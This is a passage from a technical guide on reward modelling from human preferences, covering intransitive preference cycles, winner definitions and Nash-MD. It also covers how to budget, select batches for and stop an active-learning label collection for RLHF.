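Huang and colleagues also trained policies with the hybrid, using a schedule that emphasises the scores at first. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an AI judge, the policy reached a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry with an ordinary schedule. But by their formula, the cyclic term has a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, so most of the training signal came from the scores.

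### What "best" means in a cycle

Even if a model predicts every pair correctly, you still need a rule for choosing which output to prefer. The table applies four definitions of a winner to the earlier example, where A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%.

| Winner | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Beats every other output more than half the time | None |
| Copeland | Beats the largest number of other outputs | Three-way tie |
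| Borda | Has the highest average win rate | A, with 60% |
| von Neumann | A lottery over outputs that no rival beats more than half the time | A 1/3, B 1/6, C 1/2 |

The Copeland rule is little help for small sets. With three or four outputs and no tied pairs, it picks a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner. For example, four outputs share six wins, so if none has three, at least two tie for first with two each.

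A von Neumann winner always exists, by von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. In a cycle of three, each output's share of the lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two, here 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C. C gets half the lottery, although it ties for the lowest Borda score, because it is the only output that beats A. To check the result, suppose a rival always offers A. The lottery picks A a third of the time and wins 50% of those comparisons, picks B a sixth of the time and wins 20%, and picks C half the time and wins 60%. Overall it wins exactly 50% of comparisons, and it does the same against a rival that always offers B or always offers C.

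A lottery makes more sense for a policy, which already draws its outputs at random, than for a user who wants one answer and may find a lottery an odd recommendation.

### Training a policy towards the von Neumann winner

Munos and colleagues look for the policy whose worst win rate against any other policy is as high as possible:

best policy = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Nash-MD trains a policy towards the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the preferred output wins. This equilibrium is therefore a von Neumann winner over everything the language model could write. During training, the policy competes against a blend of itself and the original model, and each step raises the probability of outputs that often beat this opponent. In a version of the problem without neural networks, the policy provably converges on the equilibrium of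 a game that also penalises moving away from the original model.

Policies can form a cycle even when outputs don't. Munos and colleagues illustrate this with nine outputs numbered by quality, where people always prefer the higher number. Each of three policies writes three of them with equal probability:

| Policy | Outputs | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 9 | Policy 2, in 5 of 9 pairings |
| 2 | 1, 6, 8 | Policy 3, in 5 of 9 pairings |
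| 3 | 3, 5, 7 | Policy 1, in 5 of 9 pairings |

A developer who compares three language models by win rate could therefore find a cycle even though every annotator ranks every output consistently. None of the three models beats an equal mix of them. But a policy that always writes output 9 never loses to another output, and a score model would rank output 9 highest. So a cycle between policies is not evidence that the reward model needs replacing.

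Average score and win rate can also conflict when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In another of the paper's examples, three outputs have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A policy that writes the worst output two thirds of the time and the best output one third of the time has an average score of 0.73. A policy that always writes the middle output has a lower average score, 0.69, but wins on average 50 of every 99 comparisons between the two.

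The strongest argument for the equilibrium concerns groups of similar size. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people whose preferences form a cycle when pooled. If one type makes up 31.3% of the population and the others 34.3% each, a policy that only maximises the fitted reward always produces the same output, and a small shift in the population makes it switch entirely to another. The equilibrium gives the three outputs probabilities of 34.3%, 34.3% and 31.3%, which change gradually as the population shifts. The contrast is much weaker in ordinary RLHF, where the penalty for moving away from the original model keeps a tiny reward gap from having a large effect.

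In a summarisation experiment with a large language model as judge, the best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF baseline 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues say the comparison isn't meant to show that either approach is superior, since the two used different models of preference. The choice of training opponent mattered more, as a policy trained only to beat the original model lost to the RLHF baseline 85% of the time.

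### The price in labels

Transitivity saves labels because it lets a model predict the result for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, without any labels on that pair. Without this assumption, K outputs have K(K − 1)/2 separate probabilities to estimate. Representing each output as a vector of two numbers falls in between, with 2K − 3 quantities to estimate after excluding changes to the vectors that don't affect any prediction.

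| Outputs | One score each | Two-number vectors | Separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 | 29 | 57 | 435 |
| 100 | 99 | 197 | 4,950 |

Estimating one probability near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 96 labels. At that precision, a budget of 5,000 labels covers 52 pairs, enough for every pair among ten outputs. For thousands of outputs, the budget is enough only if the vectors are computed from features of the text or the outputs are grouped into a few kinds.

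Finding a winner takes fewer labels than filling in the whole table of pairwise comparisons. Suppose there are 16 outputs and annotators never make mistakes. If preferences are transitive, a knockout tournament finds the best output in 15 comparisons, and a full ranking takes at least 45. Without transitivity, the tournament's winner is only a candidate. It has been compared with only four of the others and must also beat the remaining 11, so confirming a Condorcet winner takes 26 comparisons. If there is no Condorcet winner, finding the Copeland winner may take nearly all 120 comparisons, since any pair not yet compared can change the number of wins.

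When answers are noisy, the closest results come from dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and incurs a loss whenever its picks fall short of the best. In 2012, Yue and colleagues proved that under strong stochastic transitivity and a related condition on the gaps, the total loss over T comparisons among K options grows in proportion to K log T. In 2015, Dudík and colleagues gave a rate of √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors, for the von Neumann winner, which needs no transitivity. At that rate, halving the average loss per comparison takes about four times as many labels, compared with a little more than twice as many under the first result. Intransitivity doesn't account for all of that difference, because the first result also depends on a clear gap between the best option and the rest.

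Osting and colleagues list two results for active ranking. If the scores depend on d known features in a suitable way, on the order of d log n comparisons are enough to rank n outputs. The other result, by Ailon, doesn't require transitivity and needs roughly n times a power of log n comparisons. The resulting ranking is guaranteed to contradict almost as few preferences as the best possible ranking. The method needs so few comparisons because it doesn't try to learn the cycles.

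### Whether real cycles justify these models

The evidence that reward models need to represent cycles is weak. Most measured cycle rates are low enough that near-ties and labeling mistakes could explain them. Xu and colleagues say the cyclic part of crowdsourced comparisons is mainly noise and outliers, and suggest using it to find wrong labels. The datasets on which vector models clearly win were built to contain cycles. RewardBench marks some answers as right and others as wrong, so its answer key contains no cycles, and vector models' better scores there must have another cause, such as their extra capacity.

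Munos and colleagues defend these models by pointing out that pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent, if the annotators rank outputs differently. Models of pairs can also fit preferences that have a clear ranking but depart from the logistic curve. The hybrid takes little extra computation because it adds only a few numbers per output, and it reduces to Bradley–Terry when the vector term is zero.

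That last argument leaves out the risk of fitting accidental cycles. If a vector model predicts a 70% preference at each step of a cycle and the cycle is real, its average loss is 0.082 lower than with equal scores. If the three outputs are really tied, its average loss is 0.087 higher. The added flexibility therefore lowers average loss only if more than about half of the cycles the model fits at that strength are real. With one label per pair, three exactly tied outputs form a cycle a quarter of the time, so a developer without repeated labels has little reason to expect that many of the fitted cycles to be real.

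With repeated labels, the developer can test whether a circle is real by fitting both a transitive and an intransitive model and comparing their losses on fresh labels from the suspected pairs. If each answer in the circle truly beats the next 70% of the time, about 90 labels, 30 on each pair, put the expected difference two standard errors above zero. If the circle runs between recognisable kinds of answer, such as brief, thorough and friendly, the developer can add one number to the Bradley–Terry model instead of fitting a vector for every output. This number raises the log-odds of brief over thorough, thorough over friendly and friendly over brief by the same amount. In the 70% circle it is 0.85, and every label comparing two different kinds of answer helps to estimate it.

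## Running a collection from pilot to stopping

A developer who has chosen a selection rule still has to decide how many labels each step gets. Suppose the budget is 10,000 labels and the pool is the same as before, with 60,000 comparisons from 10,000 prompts. This split is only an illustration:

| Step | Labels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 500 | Shows why the labels are inconsistent |
| Random held-out set | 1,000 | Measures accuracy on comparisons the rule didn't choose |
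| Random starting batch | 1,000 | Gives the ensemble enough data to estimate its uncertainty |
| Ten selected batches | 6,000 | 4,800 comparisons from the rule and 1,200 random ones |
| Repeats | 500 | Track how often people agree on selected and random comparisons |
| Reserve | 1,000 | Pays for repairs and a final test |

The pilot with 40 prompts and three annotators comes first because its result can change every later step. Each selected batch has 480 comparisons chosen by the selection rule and 120 chosen at random. Together with the starting batch, this gives 2,200 random training labels, enough to train a second reward model as a check on the first. In each batch, a second annotator also labels 25 of the rule-chosen comparisons and 25 of the random ones.

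### The held-out set

The developer draws 800 prompts, takes one random comparison from each for the test, and removes all the outputs for those prompts from the pool so that the reward model isn't tested on outputs it trained on. Two people label each of 200 test comparisons, and one person labels each of the other 600. Removing these prompts and the pilot's leaves 54,960 comparisons in the pool.

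The double labels can be used to estimate the highest accuracy a reward model could reach. If two people agree on 73% of comparisons, even a perfect reward model would predict one person's label only 73% to 84% of the time. The limit is 73% if some comparisons are coin flips and everyone agrees on the rest, and 84% if all comparisons are equally hard. A reward model with 72% accuracy may therefore have almost no room to improve.

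Accuracy on this set of 800 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Comparing two reward models on the same labels is more precise. If the models disagree on 80 of the comparisons, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a gain of less than two points could still be due to chance.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, recommend measuring average log-likelihood instead of accuracy. Accuracy treats 60% and 90% predictions of the right answer as equally good, while log-likelihood scores them −0.51 and −0.11. Log-likelihood is therefore the better measure if the size of the reward gaps matters, as it does for training a policy.

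### How the pilot changes the plan

| Step | Original plan | Mostly random error | Mostly disagreement | Confirmed cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 500 | 500 | 500 | 800 |
| Held-out set | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Starting batch | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Selected batches | 6,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,600 |
| Repeats and other checks | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Reserve | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

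If most of the inconsistency is random error, the developer should first try clearer instructions and an "about equal" option, since these may reduce the error without using many labels. The remaining errors average out, but they reduce the information in each label. An annotator who is wrong 11% of the time provides about half a bit on a question where a perfect annotator would provide one bit. The plan therefore doubles the starting batch to give the ensemble enough information for its first uncertainty estimates.

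If the pilot instead finds two groups with different preferences, each group needs its own held-out labels, here 1,000 each. Each group also labels half of every batch, and both groups label the repeated comparisons so that the developer can find where they differ. If the developer later pools the labels and the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, weighting the equal shares back to those proportions reduces the effective number of labels to about 74% of the actual number.

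Confirming a cycle takes about 60 labels per triple, so the third plan adds 300 labels to test five suspicious triples. If the cycles are real, the developer has to choose a target mix of comparisons before buying more labels, because the mix affects which output wins. The share of each batch drawn at random from that mix then rises from 20% to 80%. In the earlier cycle where 80% of the labels went to A–B, this change would reduce the false gap between neighbouring scores from 0.34 to about 0.10.

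The 600 extra labels go to the three kinds of comparison in the cycle, 200 to each. If each kind of answer beats the next 70% of the time, the single number that describes the cycle is 0.85, and the standard error of its estimate from these labels is about 0.09.

### Why the highest-ranked comparisons are often near-duplicates

A rule that scores comparisons one at a time gives similar comparisons similar scores, so if one ranks first, the others probably rank just below it.

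In the ensemble where half the members predict a 0.1 chance that A wins and half predict 0.9, the first label has an information gain of 0.53 bits, and a second label on the same comparison adds only 0.21. Ten labels provide at most 1 bit in total, rather than the 5.3 bits found by multiplying the first label's gain by ten, because they all help determine the same thing, which half of the ensemble is right.

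Using human-labelled summaries, Melo and colleagues chose the 320 comparisons with the highest information gain. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct, and some appeared more than ten times in one batch.

The simplest protection against redundant comparisons is to allow only one per prompt, as Melikidze and colleagues did. This doesn't help when different prompts contain nearly the same request, or when many comparisons are between a brief answer and a thorough one.

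### Spreading a batch with a determinantal point process

A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets that favours sets with dissimilar members. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use one to balance information against variety. If z is a comparison's feature difference, the similarity of comparisons i and j is

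S(i, j) = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / (2ℓ²))

where ℓ sets how close two comparisons must be to count as similar. With q as the information gain of each comparison, the program builds a matrix with entries

L(i, j) = qᵢ × S(i, j) × qⱼ

The probability of choosing a batch is proportional to the determinant of the submatrix of L formed by the rows and columns for that batch's comparisons. For a batch of two, the determinant is qᵢ²qⱼ²(1 − S²), which is zero if the comparisons are identical.

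Suppose the best comparison has an information gain of 0.53. A near-copy of it (similarity 0.95) has a gain of 0.50, and an unrelated comparison (similarity 0.10) has a gain of 0.30. Adding the near-copy gives a determinant of 0.007, while adding the unrelated comparison gives 0.025, so the program picks the unrelated one.

Biyik and colleagues keep the 200 comparisons with the highest information gain and build a batch of ten from them. Checking every possible batch would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations, so the program adds one comparison at a time, each time choosing the one that increases the determinant most.

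In tests on five simulated robot tasks with 100 random reward functions each, this method learned the reward significantly better than the other batch methods on four tasks. On the fifth, the best method was successive elimination, which repeatedly finds the two most similar comparisons and drops the less informative one. Taking the ten highest-ranked comparisons was the worst method overall. The simulated users never made mistakes, and the tasks had only a few features, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to text.

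A language-model collection would benefit from a larger candidate pool and a faster method of selecting batches. A pool of 200 candidates is too small for a batch of 480, and if the highest-ranked candidates are all near-duplicates, no method can make a varied batch from them. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* suggests that faster methods may be preferable for large batches, and successive elimination is one of them.

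Second, the order of the outputs shouldn't matter. Swapping A and B changes z to −z, so the formula treats "brief against thorough" and "thorough against brief" as very different, although both compare the same qualities. Adding the similarities for both orders fixes this.

### Spreading a batch over prompts with BAL-PM

Melo and colleagues' method, BAL-PM, spreads the batch over prompts instead of feature differences. It adds a term to the information gain that rewards prompts unlike those already labelled:

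score = information gain + β × [ln D − ψ(n + 1)]

D is twice the distance from the prompt to its 13th-nearest neighbour, so it is larger for unusual prompts. n is the number of labelled comparisons whose prompts are within D/2 of this prompt. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. The term in brackets comes from an estimate of entropy, which here measures how widely the labelled prompts are spread.

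With β at 0.01, as in the experiments, the first labelled neighbour lowers a comparison's score by 0.01, and 13 labelled neighbours lower it by 0.032. If D is the same for both, a comparison with an information gain of 0.05 in a fully labelled neighbourhood therefore ranks below one with a gain of 0.03 in an unlabelled neighbourhood. The program updates n after each choice, so the penalty grows as a batch takes more comparisons from the same neighbourhood.

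BAL-PM can still select many comparisons with the same stylistic contrast if their prompts differ. The determinantal method would detect this repetition. Melo and colleagues also warn that BAL-PM may favour nonsensical prompts, since these can be far from everything else.

### How many labels BAL-PM saved

Melo and colleagues replayed human labels from a pool of about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, covering roughly 14,000 prompts. An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter model selected 320 comparisons in each of 75 rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

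BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same log-likelihood on new Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which it hadn't trained on. With frozen models of 70 and 140 billion weights, it still needed 31% to 33% fewer labels on Reddit. Information gain without the entropy term did no better than random selection on Reddit. This agrees with Gleave and Irving's negative result on similar data and suggests that near-duplicates partly caused that result.

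The saving doesn't count the 33,083 other labels that Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training each model and to choose settings such as β. That is more than the roughly 24,000 that BAL-PM selected. A developer with 10,000 labels has to tune the method on far fewer. The pool also had more than six comparisons per prompt, so a method that avoids repeated prompts had a lot of redundancy to remove. The experiment measured how well the models predicted labels but didn't train language models on the rewards.

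### Batch size and refitting

Smaller batches let each choice use more of the earlier answers, but they require more refits and more waiting. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and increasing the size, because early answers change the model most. In the 10,000-label plan, the first 600-comparison batch could be split into two batches of 300.

Refitting takes little compute if only small heads change. Melo and colleagues computed the language model's features once, which took a few hours on one graphics processor for the 7-billion-weight model. They then trained the ensemble from scratch after every batch so that early labels wouldn't keep influencing it through old weights. All 75 rounds took about a day, or roughly 20 minutes per round.

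Melikidze and colleagues instead updated their heads after each batch, using a sample of all the labels collected so far. They also trained a separate reward model on the finished dataset. A developer can do the same, using the heads only to choose comparisons. Training the full reward model once or twice during collection is worthwhile, because the heads can't be used to detect anything missing from their frozen features.

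### Choosing the candidate outputs

The selection rule can only choose from the outputs in the pool, and four outputs from one language model may form mostly near-tied pairs. Melikidze and colleagues got more variety by using 30 models and instructing each one to emphasise helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, chosen at random for each prompt. They acknowledge that generating so many outputs takes a lot of compute and suggest choosing which models to use before generating any. A smaller mix for the 10,000-label plan would be two outputs from the current policy, one from a different model and one from a weaker model.

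A fixed pool of candidates keeps the test comparable from batch to batch, and the program computes features only once. But the pool may miss outputs that exploit weaknesses in the reward model, a problem Liu and colleagues warn about. Drawing candidates from the current policy solves this, although Oh and colleagues suspect these candidates are already so relevant that random pairs work well.

A compromise is to refresh part of the pool halfway through. The developer trains a policy using the current reward model and has it write four new outputs for each of 2,000 prompts, which adds 12,000 possible comparisons to the pool. The developer then uses about 300 labels from the reserve on a random held-out sample of the new policy's outputs, drawn from prompts outside the training pool. If the reward model's accuracy is 72% on the old held-out set and 62% on the new one, the gap is about three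 standard errors, and the later batches should concentrate on the new outputs.

### What selection costs

Suppose an annotator earns $30 an hour and needs five minutes per comparison, so each label costs $2.50. If selection saves as much as BAL-PM did on Reddit, the 4,800 selected labels are as useful as about 7,160 random ones. That saves 2,360 labels, or $5,900.

Computing costs little by comparison, even though Oh and colleagues measured a 20-fold increase in cycle time. If the extra outputs, features and ten refits take 20 hours on a processor that costs $5 an hour, the total is $100.

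Waiting can cost much more. If 20 annotators sit idle for an hour before each of the ten batches, their pay comes to $6,000, which cancels the saving. The developer can avoid most of this by having annotators label each batch's 120 random comparisons and 50 repeats during the refit, since these don't depend on it. Those 170 labels keep 20 annotators busy for about 42 minutes, so a 20-minute refit causes no idle time.

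Setting up the system may be the largest cost. If an engineer needs 80 hours at $100 an hour, the total with computing is $8,100. The table shows the net result if annotators never have to wait:

| Reduction in labels needed | Net result at $2.50 per label | Net result at $20 per label | Break-even price per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$8,100 | −$8,100 | None |
| 10% | −$6,800 | +$2,600 | $15.20 |
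| 33% | −$2,200 | +$39,200 | $3.43 |

At these prices, a single collection of ordinary labels is too small to justify building a selection system. Selection makes more sense when experts provide the labels, or when the developer already has the code. The calculation also leaves out delay. Twenty annotators could finish 6,000 randomly chosen comparisons in about 25 working hours, but if each selected batch takes a day to prepare and return, ten batches take two working weeks.

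### Warning signs during the collection

| Warning sign | Possible causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy is flat while the ensemble's uncertainty falls | Accuracy has reached its limit, or the ensemble members share a mistake | Compare accuracy with the limit from the double labels, then retrain the full network |
| People agree much less on selected comparisons than on random ones | The rule is buying near-ties, or comparisons on which groups differ | Have the same annotators repeat some of the selected comparisons |
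| The rule keeps buying from one cluster | Near-duplicates, near-ties or a cycle | Compare observed and predicted win rates within the cluster |
| Scores change when the random share gets more weight | The reward model can't fit all the preferences, so the mix of comparisons matters | Compare the change with the effect of a new random seed |

A rule that looks for unclear winners, such as Zhao and Jun's, should find comparisons on which people disagree, so low agreement isn't always a fault. After four batches, the repeats cover 100 selected and 100 random comparisons. If people agree on 55% of the selected ones and 72% of the random ones, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. If annotators also often reverse their own choices, which suggests near-ties rather than different preferences, the developer should check whether held-out accuracy is still improving.

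To check whether it is buying too many similar comparisons, the program can group the pool into 100 clusters by similarity. If the clusters are the same size, an even spread would put about five of the 480 selected comparisons in each. Suppose one cluster has 40, mostly brief answers against thorough ones. If the reward model predicts 50% and brief answers win about half the time, these are near-ties, and a limit on purchases per cluster will stop the waste. If brief answers win 70% of the time, the model's prediction is off by about 2.5 standard errors even after training on these labels. Buying more of these comparisons won't correct the error if the cause is a cycle in the preferences.

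The last check in the table needs a baseline, because any two training runs differ a little. The developer trains one reward model on the labels as they are and another with the labels reweighted towards the pool. If the two models give the highest score to different outputs for 15% of prompts, while a new random seed changes the top output for only 5%, the selection has probably influenced the scores. But large weights make training noisier, so it also helps to compare both models on the held-out set.

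### When to stop

No stopping rule can guarantee that a neural reward model has learned enough. Minimax regret gives a clear stopping point when there are few options and the reward function is simple, but it requires computing the set of all reward functions that fit the labels, which nobody can do for a large network.

The most direct rule is to stop when held-out accuracy no longer improves, but checking after every batch risks stopping too early. If a batch's true gain is one point and the standard error is 1.1 points, the measured gain will be zero or negative about 18% of the time. Checking after three such batches raises the true gain to three points. If the old and new models disagree on 160 of the 800 held-out comparisons, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the chance of measuring no gain falls to about 3%.

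Later gains may be too small to measure but still worth paying for. Suppose every doubling of the training labels adds two points of accuracy. If the developer already has 7,500 labels, another 600 would add about 0.2 points for $1,500. That gain is too small to measure on the held-out set, so the developer has to estimate it from the earlier trend and decide whether it is worth the price. The estimate will be wrong if the trend changes, for example because the reward model is close to the limit set by annotator agreement.

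Another rule is to stop when the highest information gain in the pool falls below a threshold. This takes no extra labels, but it depends on the ensemble's uncertainty estimates being right. If every member shares a mistake, collection will stop without correcting it. With a threshold on predictive entropy, collection may instead never stop, because near-ties can keep the entropy above the threshold.

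The developer can also stop when new batches rarely change which output the reward model ranks first. This criterion suits best-of-N selection because it ignores ranking changes that don't affect the user. However, the top-ranked output will also stay the same if the selection rule keeps choosing near-duplicate comparisons that add no information.

If the reward model is meant for training a policy, the best evidence comes from training one and asking people to compare its outputs with those of the previous version. With 300 labels, the win rate has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so this test detects only substantial improvements. The test is too expensive to run after every batch, but the reserve can pay for it once or twice.

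It is reasonable to stop early only if held-out accuracy has been flat for three batches and no warning sign has an unresolved cause. By then, the developer has used the same held-out set for many decisions, so the measured accuracy may be too high. Buying 500 new random labels from the reserve, on prompts not used in training or earlier tests, gives a fresh estimate with a standard error of about two percentage points.
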